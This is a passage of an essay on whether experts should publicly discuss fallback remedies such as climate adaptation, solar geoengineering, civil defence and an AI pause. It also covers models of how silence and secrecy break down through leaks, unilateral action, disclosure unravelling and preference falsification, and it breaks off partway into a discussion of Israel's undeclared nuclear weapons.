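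Campaigners for emissions cuts came to see adaptation as a threat. In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, Al Gore called faith in it a "kind of laziness". Burton was the only one of his colleagues to volunteer to work on adaptation in the 1990s, and he recalls, half jokingly, that the mitigation experts treated him as the enemy. Pielke and colleagues repeat an older comparison between opponents of adaptation and religious conservatives who oppose sex education because they think it encourages the behaviour it tries to make safer.

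The fear had some basis. In 1991 the researcher Jesse Ausubel argued in *Nature* that societies were becoming less vulnerable to climate as economic life moved indoors, although that year he also wrote about the importance of cutting carbon. The Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg has since argued in newspaper columns that adaptation reduces flood risk much more effectively than climate regulation.

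Some of those who avoided discussing adaptation had no interest in protecting mitigation. Lisa Schipper, a social scientist who attended many of the UN negotiations, told Ostrander that rich countries steered away from adaptation because they feared liability for climate damage. Many groups that denied climate change also avoided adaptation, because discussing it meant admitting that the planet was warming. The silence probably lasted longer because it suited groups that otherwise disagreed.

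The field of adaptation stayed very small and short of money. Lara Hansen, who began working on adaptation for the World Wildlife Fund in the early 2000s, used to joke with colleagues that the world's experts would all fit in an elevator. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 emissions treaty, rich countries contributed to adaptation voluntarily and only towards the extra cost of human-caused climate change. Pielke and colleagues thought this made little sense for countries already suffering from floods. In parts of the Philippines, for example, officials had begun to plan for a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more.

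Several events ended the avoidance of adaptation. In 2001 George W. Bush's administration announced that it would not implement the Kyoto Protocol, which made it harder to believe that mitigation would be enough. Later that year negotiators put much more about adaptation into the next UN agreement, the Marrakesh Accords. Developing countries pressed for more in the Delhi Declaration of 2002, and in 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. In 2007 Pielke and colleagues wrote that nobody could enforce the taboo any longer, because even fast emissions cuts would take decades to affect the climate and the people most at risk were demanding help. In 2008 Gore told *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention" but had changed his mind, as Pielke noted in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (2008).

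Global emissions rose throughout the years of avoidance, so avoidance was clearly not enough to secure the better policy. Emissions might have risen faster without it, but SRM360's 2024 overview *Mitigation Displacement* concludes that it is difficult to tell.

More direct evidence from experiments suggests that the fear was largely mistaken, at least about the public. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave people a news article that described an irrigation technology as either improving efficiency, reducing emissions or protecting farms from drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than those who read the others. A second experiment did not reproduce that result, but neither experiment found that talk of adaptation weakened support for mitigation.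 Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, surveyed about 2,000 Americans, telling some that adapting would raise their food or electricity bills and giving others a general warning of environmental catastrophe. Those told about higher bills were modestly more willing to pay a higher petrol tax.

Hansen saw something similar in Florida in 2006. She showed a couple of hundred people, some from fishing and tourism businesses, a simulated flood of the Florida Keys in which only a few highway bridges and the Key West cemetery stayed above water. The audience asked to see it three times, and she later heard that interest in cutting emissions had grown in the area. She is an advocate recalling her own event, but her account, like the experiments, is evidence that planning for a danger can make it more real to people.

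### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering was less familiar than adaptation, since people have always built to withstand the weather. Its best-known form would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight, as large volcanic eruptions do. This could lower temperatures quickly and cheaply, but carbon dioxide would keep building up and acidifying the oceans. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would arrive within years.

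Scientists had known of the idea since the 1960s but seldom discussed it in public. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel prize for work on the ozone layer, called for research into it in the journal *Climatic Change*. He considered emissions cuts by far the better solution but doubted that governments would make them. Some prominent scientists thought it irresponsible to publish the essay. Mark Lawrence, an atmospheric chemist, discussed their objections in the same issue, in a commentary subtitled "to speak or not to speak". Public discussion might give politicians an excuse to delay cutting emissions, but without it everyone would be ignorant if a government decided to go ahead. Lawrence supported open discussion and research.

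Crutzen's reputation made solar geoengineering respectable enough to mention, but Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* notes that it remained on the fringes of climate research for several more years. Some organisations still want to keep it there. Climate Analytics' *Solar radiation modification* argues that there is no safe and just way to govern the technology, and that continuing to discuss governance could make the technology seem a normal option. This is a strong form of the case for silence, because it applies to discussing rules for the technology as well as the technology itself.

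### Does hearing of a fallback weaken support for prevention?

Researchers have tested this many times with solar geoengineering, because few people have heard of it and an experiment can therefore introduce the idea.

In the largest test, Merk and Wagner showed Facebook posts to about 340,000 people and counted the likes and newsletter sign-ups for a large American environmental group (*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, 2024). According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), some posts presented geoengineering as part of a sensible mix of policies, others mocked it as "Big Oil's latest excuse", and a comparison set made the usual case for cutting emissions. Mentioning geoengineering made little or no difference to engagement, except when the messenger or the message was extreme.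 These were real choices rather than survey answers, although liking a post takes almost no effort.

*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment that randomly assigned 2,509 Americans to read about stratospheric spraying and its risks, the need to cut emissions, both, or neither. Participants then rated eight policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards. Reading about spraying had no significant effect on average support for the policies. It lowered people's confidence that technology could solve climate change without emissions cuts (by 0.14 standard deviations) and increased their worry about having to use unproven technologies later (by 0.20). Among people initially unconcerned about warming, it slightly raised support for the policies.

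Other results are mixed. In a 2016 German experiment, which Antoan and colleagues review, people who learned about spraying were willing to pay more to offset their own emissions. In a 2017 American experiment, learning about machines and crops that would remove carbon dioxide from the air made climate change seem less threatening, which reduced support for emissions cuts. Raimi and colleagues (2019) described solar geoengineering in several ways and found that support for cuts fell only when they presented it as a great solution that left little else to do. The moral hazard therefore seems to come mainly from overselling the fallback, which suggests that scientists should describe it accurately rather than avoid discussing it.

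A recent laboratory game gives the fear more support. In *Climate Intervention and Mitigation* (2026), Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy had players decide how much to contribute to preventing a shared loss when geoengineering was available. Its availability generally increased contributions, perhaps because some players feared its side effects. But contributions fell significantly as the technology became more effective and more certain, and the players who stood to gain most from it tended to cut back. People who have just heard of a strange and risky idea may react differently from people who have come to rely on it. However, a more effective technology also removes more of the damage, so lower contributions don't by themselves mean everyone ends up worse off.

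A more serious objection is that these experiments study the wrong people. Olaf Corry, who works on the politics of climate change, made this point in an online discussion of the paper by Antoan and colleagues. Most Americans already tell pollsters they want faster action on emissions, but they have not got it. Governments and energy companies will largely decide how geoengineering affects climate policy, and a survey of voters can't show how those governments and companies will react. Michael MacCracken, a veteran climate scientist, replied that solar and wind power are now so cheap that a return to fossil fuels is unlikely. Corry answered that oil and gas companies still have large investments to protect and strong lobbies to do it. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, a newer review of the evidence, also concludes that we can learn little about companies and governments from public attitudes.

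An economic model shows how the effect could occur without any change in public opinion. In *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), geoengineering lowers temperatures, which lowers the carbon tax that best balances costs and benefits. Emissions then rise, fossil fuels become more valuable and the move to clean energy slows. Research on removing carbon dioxide is also lower than it would be without geoengineering until the concentration in the air passes 706 parts per million, compared with about 430 today. The model assumes that governments set the carbon tax at the ideal level. Real carbon taxes are rarely close to it, so geoengineering may reduce them less. According to SRM360's 2024 overview, governments have so far not clearly used geoengineering as a reason to cut emissions less, though some interest groups probably will.

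Corry is right that Antoan and colleagues can't rule out moral hazard with a survey. But his objection also weakens the case for silence. An oil company that wanted to promote geoengineering would not need climate scientists to bring it up first, and their silence would leave fewer people able to contradict its claims. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (Magistro, Debnath and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,123 American voters that support depended much more on whether the message came from the voter's own party than on how it presented the technology. If a party leader adopts geoengineering as a substitute for emissions cuts, warnings from scientists may come too late to persuade many of that party's voters.

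### Shelters and nuclear war

Mockery stopped an American civil defence programme in the 1980s. In 1982 Ronald Reagan's administration asked Congress for $4.2 billion over seven years, largely to plan the evacuation of cities before a nuclear attack. Critics feared that leaders who expected most of the population to survive would be more willing to go to war. T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, gave them their best material for ridicule when he told the journalist Robert Scheer that people could dig a hole, cover it with doors and pile earth on top, and that everyone would survive if there were enough shovels. Scheer titled his book *With Enough Shovels*. Congress refused most of the money, many local governments would not take part, and the administration had given up the evacuation plans by the mid-1980s.

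Nobody can say whether this made war less likely. Switzerland built shelters for nearly its whole population without becoming more warlike, but it could not have started a nuclear war because it had no nuclear weapons. The ridicule probably did little harm in this case because the plan was poor. Evacuating a city takes days, and a Soviet missile would arrive in about half an hour. But the ridicule also discredited simpler advice, such as staying indoors for the first day or two, which could save many people outside the blast but in the path of the fallout.

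### The AI pause

An AI pause is a temporary or conditional halt to the development of more powerful AI systems. The objection to taking it seriously is that doing so would discredit smaller measures. Many people who worked on AI safety reasoned this way in 2023, according to an essay published that October by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture. These people thought that stopping progress towards human-level AI would be good but wasn't going to happen. They believed that if they said it would be good, politicians would take them less seriously on measures that could pass, so they talked only about those measures.

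One such measure was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to add safeguards or stop once its models reach certain dangerous abilities. Leahy and Alfour complained that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had used these policies to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

Leahy and Alfour's essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, argues that people who hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads others are lying, whatever their intentions. It also argues that this silence is self-defeating. The two said that people had often told them most of the AI safety community disagreed with them, and they blamed this on members who agreed in private but would not say so.

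This can happen even if nobody intends it. Suppose 60 of 100 experts privately favour a halt, but each will say so only after ten others have. Nobody speaks, and a minister who asks around concludes that the idea has no support. If ten of them spoke anyway, the other fifty would follow. An idea can therefore stay outside the Overton window even though most of the people keeping it there want it adopted.

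The most popular reply to the essay objected to the word "lying". Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, so long as they don't misstate what they want. This seems right, but a campaigner who calls $20 absurd while privately favouring it misleads people and makes it harder for others to ask for it openly. *We're Not Ready*, a post from the same period, shows that people can decline to endorse a pause without misleading anyone in this way. It says a pause would be bad if it were patchily enforced and rested on executive orders that the next party in power would probably overturn, but calls this a guess. It also offers no settled view on which policy to advocate, and disclaims any wish to be an obstacle if many more people turn out to agree about the danger.

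Evidence of how much credibility people lose by endorsing an AI pause is hard to find. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it, so the public did not consider the idea absurd, although a larger share, 70%, wanted the government to regulate AI. More moderate proposals could also fail. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety plans, audits and whistleblower protections from developers of the largest models, without a pause. Leading AI companies opposed it and the governor vetoed it. This is only one case, and the bill might have done worse if its supporters had also been demanding a pause.

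The fullest political argument against the pause is Leicht's *Press Play To Continue*, which appeared in 2026 after Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. It argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risks should oppose the pause. The idea appeals to the populist wings of both parties, but it needs the votes of moderates, who distrust anything those wings agree on. Condemning the pause could become an easy way for moderates to show that they are not against technology. Leicht also thinks that any pause that passed would be the wrong one, because politicians who wanted a victory before the next election would halt development in the United States and leave the difficult international treaty for later. Computing power and talent would then move to countries with less interest in safety.

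The reply *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that Leicht assumes politics will stay much the same, when concern about AI is growing faster than concern about any other issue. It also asks what supporters of audits and transparency would do if an audit found that a system was too dangerous to build. On the treaty, it predicts that the American security establishment would resist a pause that applied only to the United States, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international version. Leicht answered that this scenario requires officials who can delay a popular measure for months or years but lack the power or interest to kill it.

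Leicht's argument about the treaty is stronger than the reply, which depends on several uncertain predictions all coming true. But the question about audits is a good one, because Leicht's own plan ends in "surgical policy interventions" that the essay does not specify. Leicht calls supporters of a pause Luddites but also gives reasons, which help readers tell a workable pause from a harmful one in a way that dismissal alone would not.

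### Radical flanks

Supporters of a pause often reply that even a failed campaign would help, because it would make other AI rules look moderate. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, the effect of a movement's more extreme wing on support for its moderate wing. It can be positive or negative, and people who keep their distance from a pause fear that it would reduce support for more moderate rules.

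In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. In two online experiments with 2,772 people, they described a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and varied the description of a second group. Support for the moderate group rose when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The description of the moderate group did not change, but the group seemed less radical by contrast, and participants identified with it more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

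Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a group that opposes new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study had no comparison group that had missed the protests, so other news may have affected both awareness and support.

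These studies give little support to either side of the argument over AI. Most campaigners for a pause have a radical agenda but use ordinary tactics such as petitions, lawful marches and, in the case of the campaign group ControlAI, briefings for lawmakers. Simpson and colleagues' results don't suggest that such a campaign will raise or lower support for milder rules. In both studies, even disruptive or destructive tactics by one group were associated with more support for a moderate group in the same movement.

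Both studies also measured what the public thought of particular organisations, whereas the credibility argument is mostly about legislators. Leicht argues that the effect needs moderates who share the radicals' goals, and that the pause has none in Congress. Moderate Democrats did not offer a gentler version of the Sanders bill, and some called it "idiocy" within hours. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that talk of a pause can raise concern about AI in general, which could lead to support for other measures, such as controls built into computer chips. Nobody has yet tested either claim on legislators.

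### When the dismissed response is needed

Ridiculing a remedy may help the better policy, but if that policy fails, people will need the remedy and nobody will have prepared it. The harm is greatest when the remedy takes a long time to develop. Burton told Ostrander that engineers had designed some of Britain's railway lines for the climate of the past 50 years, and the lines then performed badly in the 2022 heatwave. Specialists in mitigation and adaptation had also worked apart for so long that some projects to cut emissions took no account of a hotter climate. A hydroelectric dam, for instance, may not produce enough power in a drought.

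Rules can be missing as well as research. *Framing Adaptation to Climate Change* (2008) found that the UN climate convention still had no coherent institutions for adaptation 16 years after governments adopted the convention. Solar geoengineering has started to attract money before the rules are in place. Chalmin's *Geoengineering the Stratosphere*, written for a group that opposes the technology, reports that research funding almost tripled in 2025 and that the start-up Stardust Solutions raised $60 million for outdoor experiments. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) still lists as open questions who should control such work and who should pay if it does harm. Many US state legislatures have considered bills to ban or strictly regulate solar geoengineering.

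The public has not waited for scientists to explain the subject either. In a survey reported in *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (2025), 20% of respondents thought it at least partly true that the government was already putting chemicals into the air to counteract global warming, and nearly half were unsure. Scientists' reticence did not create these conspiracy theories, which are older than Crutzen's essay, but it did mean that many people first heard about geoengineering from conspiracy theorists or from a story like the one about the Alameda test.

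The same problem could arise with AI. An effective pause would need a treaty that enough countries would sign, ways to verify compliance, and criteria for resuming development. Leicht notes that researchers have some sound technical ideas for a treaty but very little political strategy for getting one. If an accident suddenly made a pause popular, legislators would have to use whatever plans existed, and the hurried national version that Leicht fears would be the easiest to write. Even people who hope a pause is never needed therefore have a reason to work out the details beforehand. This work might make a bad pause slightly more likely by making the idea more respectable, but it would also give legislators something better to pass.

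People can call a remedy inferior without trying to make it unmentionable. In *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, Peeters (2025) argues that talk of adaptation, carbon removal and solar geoengineering already distracts from mitigation, but he still discusses all three. He would rely on adaptation as little as possible, reserve carbon removal for past emissions and those hardest to avoid, and avoid solar geoengineering or, at worst, minimise its use. A government that accepted this ranking could still pay for sea walls and a modest research programme.

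Ridicule also affects who speaks for an idea. If respected scientists keep quiet, its remaining advocates are more often people with a product to sell or no standing in the field. They make the idea look worse than it is, which seems to justify the ridicule. Crutzen could end the silence on geoengineering partly because he already had a Nobel prize.

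## What makes silence break down?

A single essay by Crutzen ended scientists' reticence about geoengineering. Other silences have ended because an employee leaked documents, an outsider noticed that something was missing, or people who were losing an argument in private took it to the public. In simple models, the risk that a silence will end grows with time and with the number of people involved. Most of the models' inputs are guesses, so the models are better for comparing arrangements for keeping quiet than for predicting when one will end.

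### Leaks

The more people know a secret, and the longer they have to keep it, the likelier it is that one of them will let it out. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this into a formula, hoping to show that nobody could have hidden a faked moon landing or a cure for cancer. Suppose that N people know a secret, that each has the same small probability p of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. The probability that at least one of them leaks in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this as a constant rate, so the probability L that the secret is out within t years is

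L = 1 − exp(−t [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one person leaks a secret in a given year, from three American scandals. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme in 2013, after about six years. Peter Buxtun, a public health official, exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972. Government doctors had kept withholding treatment from Black men with syphilis for some 25 years after penicillin became available. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory in 1998, having written to his superiors about it since 1992. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and that everyone who might have known did know: 30,000 people for PRISM, 6,700 for Tuskegee and 500 for the FBI. These assumptions gave a leak rate of about 4 in a million per person per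 year for the first two, and 245 in a million for the FBI.

Suppose that 10,000 people keep a secret for 25 years at the lower rate. The chance of a leak in any one year is 3.9%. Multiplying by 25 gives 0.98, and 1 − exp(−0.98) is about 62%. At the FBI's rate, the chance would reach 60% in the first year. The same formula gives the largest group that can keep the chance of exposure below 5%:

| Years of secrecy | Largest group at 4 in a million | Largest group at 245 in a million |
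|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 2,500 | about 42 |
| 10 | about 1,260 | about 21 |
| 25 | about 500 | about 8 |
| 50 | about 250 | about 4 |

The original paper contained a mistake about groups that shrink as members die or leave. For 5,000 people whose number halved every ten years, it showed the chance of exposure rising to 12% after 14 years and then falling, as if the public could unlearn a secret. A reader who posted as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed this out on the journal's website within days. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time:

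L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁽ˢ⁾] ds)

Here N(s) is the number of people who know at time s. In the same example, the chance now rises and levels off at about 30%. The results for groups of constant size, including the table, did not change. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the corrected formula with the same low leak rate, converted from years to weeks. The unit matters for very large groups because a yearly rate caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 63%, even if millions of people know, whereas a weekly rate applies that cap only to the first week. The simpler expression 1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵗ has no such cap, and gives 63% instead of 62% in the worked example.

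The estimate of p is a bigger problem than the algebra. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that it rests on three cases and that the group sizes are guesses, since perhaps only hundreds of people, or even tens, knew about PRISM. If 300 knew, the leak rate was a hundred times higher than Grimes thought. Grimes deliberately overcounted to make p low, which favours the conspirators. But overcounting again when he applies the formula would cancel that advantage, and he probably does so when he assumes that all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have known about a faked moon landing. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, suggests that a few hundred people might have been enough to fake it.

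All three secrets also came out, so the sample is biased towards failures of secrecy. Grimes accepts that this may have made p too high, but thinks his cautious choices outweigh it. Hagen adds, following the philosopher M Dentith, that none of the three men who exposed these secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. Whitehurst and Buxtun discovered the wrongdoing at work and complained, and went outside their organisations only after their superiors had ignored them. The number of people who might discover a secret by accident is much harder to estimate than the number who are meant to keep it.

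The Tuskegee study was never really a secret, because its doctors had published their findings in medical journals. But it got little public attention, and it ended when the press took it up. Whitehurst's hundreds of letters had no such effect while only his superiors read them. The formula is therefore a better guide to when information will get out than to when anyone will act on it.

People are also more likely to talk when they have little to lose and much to gain by it. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members are in this position, according to *Suspicious conspiracy theories*. Scientists who keep quiet for the sake of safety usually face no prison sentence for speaking, and some will think speaking is their duty, so they probably leak much more often than the staff of an intelligence agency.

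### Acting alone

Silence can fail even if everyone is careful and wants the same outcome. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group in which any member can take some step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, without the consent of the others. Suppose that publishing would in fact do more harm than good. Each person estimates its value with some random error, and publishes if the estimate comes out positive. Let p be the probability that one person makes this mistake. That person holds back with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all N people hold back with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the probability that somebody publishes is

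P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The formula is the same as for a leak within one year, but p is now the chance of an honest mistake rather than of disloyalty or carelessness. If p is 5%, the chance that someone publishes is 23% in a group of 5 and 79% in a group of 30. People who read the same papers and hear the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these chances. If all 30 members always agreed, the chance would be 5%.

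The arithmetic also applies when any one person can block a step that needs everyone's consent, as Joliot did in 1939. Bostrom and colleagues also cite the American magazine *The Progressive*. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. The magazine's staff worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny.

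Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They can pool their information and try to agree. They can discount their own enthusiasm, as sensible bidders at an auction do, because the keenest person has probably overestimated the value. Or they can keep their own opinion but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. In the group of five, a vote would cut the chance of wrongly publishing from 23% to about 0.1%, because three people would have to make the same mistake independently. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended some genetic engineering experiments until they could meet at Asilomar the following February.

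These remedies have limits. Sharing the information may be what the group is trying to avoid, and its members may not know who the others are. A national law only moves the problem to the international level, where the most permissive country decides. It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among a technology's developers favours release, because it excludes people who thought the technology too dangerous to work on.

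Conformity can also suppress a disclosure that would do good. Most of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg gave to the press in 1971, presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that outsiders might have voted for the leak, and that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. The first reply is better, but it gives up the idea that insiders should decide among themselves. The principle is most convincing for technical details that would help someone build a weapon, and least convincing when the voters are the people disclosure would embarrass.

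### What outsiders infer

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed how silence can give a secret away. Suppose eleven companies sell products with hazards of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and each can prove its figure at no cost. Buyers know that every company has measured its hazard, and at first they assume that a silent company's hazard is the average, 5.

The companies with hazards from 0 to 4 publish because buyers overestimate their hazards. Buyers then realise that the silent companies range from 5 to 10, with an average of 7.5, so the companies at 5, 6 and 7 publish too. The average of those still silent is now 9, so the company at 8 publishes, and then the company at 9. Only the most dangerous company stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its hazard is 10. Economists call this process unravelling.

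Unravelling fails if buyers can't tell whether a company has anything to hide. Suppose each company has an even chance of having measured its hazard. Companies that know their hazard is 6 or above can then pass for companies that haven't measured theirs, and the process stops with buyers assuming that a silent company is at about 5.9. Unravelling also fails if disclosure would harm even a safe company. A laboratory may have to reveal how it does its work to prove that the work is safe, so its silence is weak evidence of danger.

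Silence also won't break down unless buyers are suspicious enough of it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many recipients assumed the withheld news was better than it was unless they received repeated feedback. Low salience makes this worse, since people who aren't thinking about a hazard won't wonder why nobody mentions it. Flerov could draw a conclusion from the gap in the journals because he knew whose papers should have been there.

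Repeated probing makes silence harder to keep. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire compares hidden defences to a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser but not the friends who hear about it. Similarly, an agency can evade one reporter's question, but several reporters who compare the answers they received may work out what it is avoiding. Swire also thinks government agencies have strong incentives to hide more than is good for society, because they face no competitors.

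### When bad news doesn't reach the top

The opposite problem arises when silence carries little or no information because people would keep quiet whether or not something was wrong. Suppose a plant manager thinks there is an even chance of a serious fault. If engineers report 90% of such faults, hearing nothing lowers the chance to 9%. If they are afraid and report just 10%, hearing nothing lowers it only to 47%. A manager who doesn't know about the fear will feel much safer than the evidence justifies.

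*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) illustrates this with a story from the court of China's Qin dynasty. The chancellor, Zhao Gao, presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some said nothing, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who called it a deer prosecuted. After that, the emperor could learn little from his officials' agreement or silence, although he still had the formal power to decide everything.

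Niu suspects that modern governments can lose sight of failures in a less brutal way, as staff and software filter and summarise what reaches the people in charge. A comparison of countries from 2016 to 2024 found that those with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. These governments may resolve failures internally before anyone outside notices, or they may have fewer failures in the first place, and the data can't show which. The distinction matters to anyone relying on silence, because a fault that nobody reports will probably come to light through an accident.

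### The losing side

Some people end a silence because they are losing while it lasts. The American political scientist Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, argued that slight changes in a conflict's visibility, or in the number of people involved, can have great consequences. In a later book he compared politics to a street fight that draws a crowd. The crowd often decides the fight, so the losing side has a reason to bring it in.

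Suppose that a committee of ten votes seven to three for a private deal. If 100 outsiders join the decision, the three can win with the support of 53 of them. If winning would benefit the three ten times as much as a public campaign would hurt them, they gain on average by going public when their chance of success is above 10%. The seven already have what they want and can only lose from publicity. A private deal is therefore fragile if it leaves somebody with nothing, and its supporters may do better to offer the losers a concession than to ask them to keep quiet.

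*Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008) draws on more than 300 interviews about 98 randomly chosen policy issues in Washington. Across these issues, 81 sides defended existing policy and 133 wanted to change it. More than a third of the challengers complained of inattention or lack of support, compared with 17% of the defenders. Challengers also worked harder to recruit allies. About 85% contacted ordinary members of Congress or their staff, compared with 73% of defenders, and they were twice as likely to draft legislation. Nearly half of the defenders made only negative arguments, since they could raise doubts about a proposal without having to praise the current policy.

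This fits Schattschneider's argument, but most of these tactics brought in more legislators rather than more voters. A losing side often has an easier option than a public campaign. If it does campaign, it may fail to get the public's attention because, as Schattschneider noted, a bigger conflict can draw that attention away. A war or an election can keep an arrangement quiet for years after somebody has tried to expose it.

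### Private doubts

Experts who privately favour an AI pause may all stay quiet because each is waiting for others to speak first. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's (1978) model of this kind of waiting, a person's threshold for joining a riot is the share of the group that must join first. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) applied the idea to people who hide their political views. He pointed out that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall in 1979, and that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, was surprised.

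Take ten people who privately doubt an official reassurance. Each will say so once a certain number of others have, and those numbers are

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

The first person speaks regardless. Nobody else will speak after only one, so the silence holds. Now suppose that something makes one of the people with a threshold of 2 slightly bolder, so that one other speaker is enough:

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

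The second person joins the first, the third joins the two of them, and so on until nine people have spoken. The tenth stays silent because their threshold is higher than nine, the number of other people in the group. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.7 to 4.6, so even a survey that measured everyone's courage accurately might not have revealed the danger. Bolder people don't always make a silence less stable. If all ten had a threshold of 1, nobody would ever speak, because each would be waiting for someone else to go first.

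Kuran's 1991 article *Now out of Never* used this reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People hid their dislike of their governments, and so misled one another about the chance of a successful uprising. The model is hard to test, because nobody can observe thresholds beforehand and almost any sudden collapse fits it afterwards. But it gives a good reason not to treat a lack of open dissent as evidence that an arrangement to keep quiet will last.

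### When quiet stops paying

A simple rule, offered purely as an illustration, combines these risks. Let b be the benefit of staying quiet for one more year, h the chance of exposure in that year, and D the damage that exposure would do, beyond the damage from disclosing voluntarily now. Staying quiet pays only while

b > hD

Suppose that b is 10 and D is 100, and that each person who knows has a 1% chance of talking in a given year. If five people know, h is 4.9% and the expected damage is 4.9 a year, which is less than b. If thirty know, h is 26% and the expected damage rises to 26 a year, which is more than b. In this example, staying quiet is worthwhile only if no more than ten people know.

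The damage from exposure, D, often grows with time, because each new reassurance adds to the eventual loss of trust and a fault can do more harm the longer it stays hidden. Suppose that D starts at 100 and rises by 20 a year. With five people, staying quiet is the better choice for the first six years. In the seventh, D is 220 and the expected damage is 10.8, so disclosure becomes the better choice even though the chance of exposure has not changed.

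However, the people who make this decision may not suffer the consequences. An official who plans to leave in two years has only about a 10% chance of still being in office when the secret comes out, but would face the anger now by disclosing it. Each official may therefore leave the disclosure to a successor, for whom it will be more damaging.

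## Which quiet arrangements have lasted, and why?

Some people who want specialists to deal with the risks of AI argue that officials quietly handled the best-managed risks, such as asteroid impacts and biological weapons, without demand from voters. Biological weapons are a poor example, because Nixon renounced them publicly and the Soviet programme grew anyway. Asteroids are a better one, though ridicule held the work back and publicity got it moving. Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons are a stronger case of lasting silence. Fluoridation of American drinking water was adopted with little public involvement and lasted for decades before it ran into trouble.

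### Israel's undeclared bomb

Israel had a nuclear device by 1967 but has never officially said so. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) uses declassified documents to trace how the United States came to accept this. By early 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel would soon have a bomb, and Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to stop it. Israel was waiting for Phantom jets it had ordered from the United States, and some officials hoped to use them as leverage. Nixon refused, so American diplomats could do little more than ask questions.

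In July they asked Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador, whether Israel would sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whether it would deploy missiles, and what it meant by its promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Rabin had suggested the previous year that a country had not introduced a weapon if it had neither tested nor publicised it.

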